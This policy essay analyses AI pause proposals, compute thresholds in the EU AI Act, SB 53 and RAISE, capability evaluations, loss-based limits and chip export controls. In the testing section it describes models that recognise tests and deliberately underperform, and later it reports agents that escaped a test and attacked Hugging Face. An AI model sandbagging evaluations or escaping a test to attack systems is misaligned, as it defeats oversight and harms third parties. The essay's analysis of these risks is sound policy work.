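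In his second essay, from November, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in Congress, would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also give the government emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of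 its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

That is a long delay at the current pace of AI progress. If METR's latest trend continued, time horizons would grow 32-fold in 18 months, from 27 hours to about five working months. That growth could happen before the government imposed any limit, even if Congress passed the bill today.

### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Opponents of a pause worry about an overhang: chips and methods would accumulate during the pause, and labs could use them all at once when it ended. Labs could then skip the intermediate models from which researchers would have learned what goes wrong.

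Supporters reply that researchers would have time to study the best existing models without starting again every few months. Governments could set up audits and inspections in the meantime. The jump would also take time, since large training runs take months and regulators could raise the limit in steps.

A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a pause lasts P years, and the potential for more capable AI keeps growing at a share s of its normal rate. If labs use all the stored potential soon afterwards, then

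lasting delay = (1 − s) × P

stored jump = s × P

where the jump is measured in years of normal progress. With a two-year pause and s = 0.75, advanced AI arrives six months later than it would have, and labs make 18 months' worth of progress in a short time. If s = 1, the pause causes no lasting delay at all, although researchers still get two years to work on models they know.

If the pause covers only large training runs, s is probably high, because companies also buy chips to serve customers and can keep testing methods on small models. It would be lower if some of the best methods outperform others only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, because labs couldn't discover those methods during a pause. Limiting AI systems that do AI research would lower s further. Nobody has tried an industry-wide pause, so there is no direct evidence of how large s would be.

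A slowdown caused by scarce chips or money creates much less of an overhang than a pause in which labs stop training but everyone keeps buying chips. If purchases of computing power halved, total capacity would grow only about 1.8-fold in four years, compared with 39-fold if it grew 2.5× a year. A year of such a slowdown would delay advanced AI more than a year of such a pause. However, governments can choose when a pause happens and require labs to do safety work during it, which they can't do with a crash.

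A speed limit on training compute would keep the intermediate models but could still create an overhang. If labs could increase training compute 5× a year and the law allowed only 2×, then after three years they would be able to use about 16 times as much compute as the law allowed. To prevent a sudden jump, governments would have to limit chip purchases as well, or keep the speed limit in place.

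### Planning for 18 months or for ten years

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, would shift its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

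The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar change at another team, which now tests its methods on practical problems with today's models. One of the talk's motivating examples is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

Todd's odds give some support to Anthropic's decision. On his estimates, work that takes 18 months has a 77% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives, compared with 42% for work that takes six years. If finished in time, the six-year project would have to be worth about 1.8 times as much to have the same expected value. A full explanation of how models work might well be worth that much more, but the team also had reason to doubt that it would find one.

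If every team made the same choice, the field would waste much of the time that a plateau might provide. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while others hedge across different timelines. It has also given $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

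Some safety investments are useful no matter how the growth of inputs ends. Trained staff can work on whatever models exist, and evaluators need harder tests ready whether models improve quickly or slowly. Inspections between rival labs are another example. They would look for security risks before a model's release, and the same inspectors could later help check whether labs were keeping to an agreed limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting such inspections.

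The value of other investments depends on how the growth ends. Chips bought in advance lose value in a crash, and slow theoretical research is useful mainly if progress slows. Money held outside AI shares would be most valuable in a crash, because a donor who sold some AI shares now could use the money then to hire researchers and rent chips, when both were cheap and other funders were cutting back.

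## Do safety rules based on compute still work if other inputs take over?

Rules based on training compute still identify most of the largest AI developers, but they are getting worse at identifying the most capable models. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold above which California's AI safety law counts a model as "frontier". If algorithms keep improving, more models will fall below that level. Every alternative trigger also has weaknesses, so lawmakers will probably have to combine several.

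### Why regulators chose training compute

A compute threshold applies a rule to a model once its training compute passes a fixed number of operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the main reasons for using one. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's secrets. More compute had also reliably made models better, so a developer who used less to avoid the rules would usually get a weaker model.

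A threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $170 million.

### The main thresholds

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and adds duties for companies with high revenue, according to a California Assembly analysis.

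| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a basic transparency report |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and apply a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

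California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a required level of safety for models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with the same compute threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadlines depend on severity. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

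By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer are known to exceed 10^26, and secrecy makes newer models hard to count. Some models are very close to a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would put the model over the threshold if regulators count it.

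### How quickly better algorithms undermine a threshold

The time until a smaller training run can match today's model at the threshold is

years = log(threshold / compute of the smaller run) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with a tenth of the compute catches up in 1.3 years. By spring 2028, a developer could then use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The estimates of efficiency are very uncertain, but even a much lower rate gives a threshold a short life:

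| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough | Years until a hundredth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Small models would take longer to catch up if the best new methods help mainly in large training runs.

Anthropic's disclosure worried some supporters of international limits on AI. backslashN pointed out that the company's figures include reinforcement learning, and called them bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. About 32,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, 5,400 would be enough to reach the same capability a year later. The year after that, about 900 would be enough, and a hidden site that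 small would be far harder to find.

Nesov replied that the damage depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If a dangerous model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods cut that to a third, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP. At sixfold yearly gains, though, methods would improve threefold in only about seven months.

### Compute that escapes the count

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% and measuring again after every change would have been impractical. Reinforcement learning has since made this advice outdated. Suppose a lab spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and then runs eight stages of reinforcement learning at 10^25 FLOP each. The total, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds California's threshold, but no single stage comes close to it.

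California's law does cover this case. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Generating training data is a bigger gap. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters writes ten versions of each text, and the developer trains a new model of the same size on the best 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while generating the text takes 1.2 × 10^26. California's list doesn't mention data generation, while the EU's list does but appears in a recital, the part of a law that explains its aims.

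None of these counts includes the compute a model uses after release. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more compute for each answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

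If the rules also counted the compute used to run a model, the total would mostly measure how popular the model is. A model with 100 billion parameters uses 10^26 FLOP to write 500 trillion tokens, whether it is helping with homework or planning cyberattacks.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They think regulators should use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine, and should then decide what safeguards a model needs based on the examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position.

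This is a good defence of using thresholds to find developers. SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26 FLOP, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute is likely to have at least one. The defence is weaker for finding individual models, because if some of the most capable ones fall below the threshold, they are never examined.

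Lawmakers can update the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today, it would have to fall as quickly as efficiency improves. The table uses assumed yearly gains of sixfold in efficiency and 1.49-fold in chip performance per dollar.

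| Years from now | Threshold for the same capability, in FLOP | Cost of a training run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | $170 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $240,000 |

Within two or three years, the rules would apply to small start-ups and university groups. Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow would avoid this, but it would exempt models that lawmakers now consider risky enough to regulate. Exempting them makes sense if society learns to cope with each level of capability, for example by fixing the software flaws that AI can find. It makes much less sense if the models can help people build biological weapons, because that capability may stay dangerous for a long time.

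### Testing capabilities directly

A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of biological weapons risk in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. This measure is much closer to the actual risk than a count of operations, and it automatically accounts for better algorithms.

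However, such tests come after at least part of the training, and they are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% interval), which is enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

Even this calculation assumes that the model is trying to complete the task. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. If a model can do a task 60% of the time but deliberately fails two thirds of the attempts it could have completed, testers will measure a success rate of about 20%. Running more attempts would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

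Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using unsolved problems. These would help to track progress in the most capable models, but a model that can't solve an open problem in mathematics may still be able to break into a computer network.

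### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal for pacing AI uses pretraining loss together with other measurements. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers often convert it into perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how capable the finished model will be.

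In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with other labs on shared measures. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit and wants any complete set of rules to make up for them.

Pretraining loss doesn't change when a lab adds reinforcement learning, so a lab that had reached a limit on it could keep improving its models that way, much as OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3. Loss is also difficult to compare between labs, because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into tokens. An auditor would need to test every model on the same secret text and adjust for the different tokens.

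### Rules for companies, and access before release

Lawmakers can also regulate companies instead of models. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Splitting the training into stages wouldn't help a company avoid this rule.

Revenue is a less reliable trigger than spending. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that took in $400 million that year and then grew 12-fold, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue recently did, would be taking in $4.8 billion a year before the additional duties applied. A lab funded by investors might never reach the revenue trigger.

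In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use all their compute, with independent auditors checking the figures. These disclosures would reveal experiments, data generation and many small training stages. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. But the auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and companies could relabel it. Some of the compute for customers in the example also produces training data.

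A law can cover an AI company but impose duties that don't fit the danger. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although OpenAI is the kind of company the law targets. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed.

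In November California published recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The recommendations also include independent testing at every stage of development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards for everyone would remove the need for a trigger, but they would have to be light enough for a small start-up to meet or vary with risk, and varying them would require a trigger again.

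Governments could also demand access to models before release. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that developers have tested a model properly before releasing it. Government testers could combine results from several labs with classified knowledge of threats, but they would face the same problems as other testers, often with less time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Labs can also use a model for their own research without ever releasing it. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies, with the same access as employees, would address both problems better, provided that the evaluators could report what they found.

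### Do chip export controls still work?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Like compute thresholds, these controls lose force if algorithms can replace chips. Suppose a rival country has a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good algorithms. It will then trail the leader by

years = log(10) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

where effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold and the rival is eight months behind. If compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving, the rival would be 1.3 years behind. A plateau could therefore make a given chip advantage last longer, unless the rival used the time to build its own chips.

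Whether the rival can have equally good algorithms depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. Under the formula for research effort used by Whitfill and Wu, if compute and researchers are equally important and good substitutes (σ = 2), a country with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same number of researchers has 43% of the leader's research effort. It can match the leader by employing 2.8 times as many researchers. If compute and researchers are instead poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), the country has only 18%, and no number of extra researchers can close the gap. Export controls would then slow the rival's training runs and also its progress on algorithms, at least until it copied the leader's methods.

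Export controls also limit how many AI systems a country can run. Better algorithms let both sides run more, but with the same models and methods, a country with a tenth of the chips can still run only about a tenth as many. This makes the controls more useful for preserving a lead in large-scale use of AI than for preventing a rival from gaining any particular capability.
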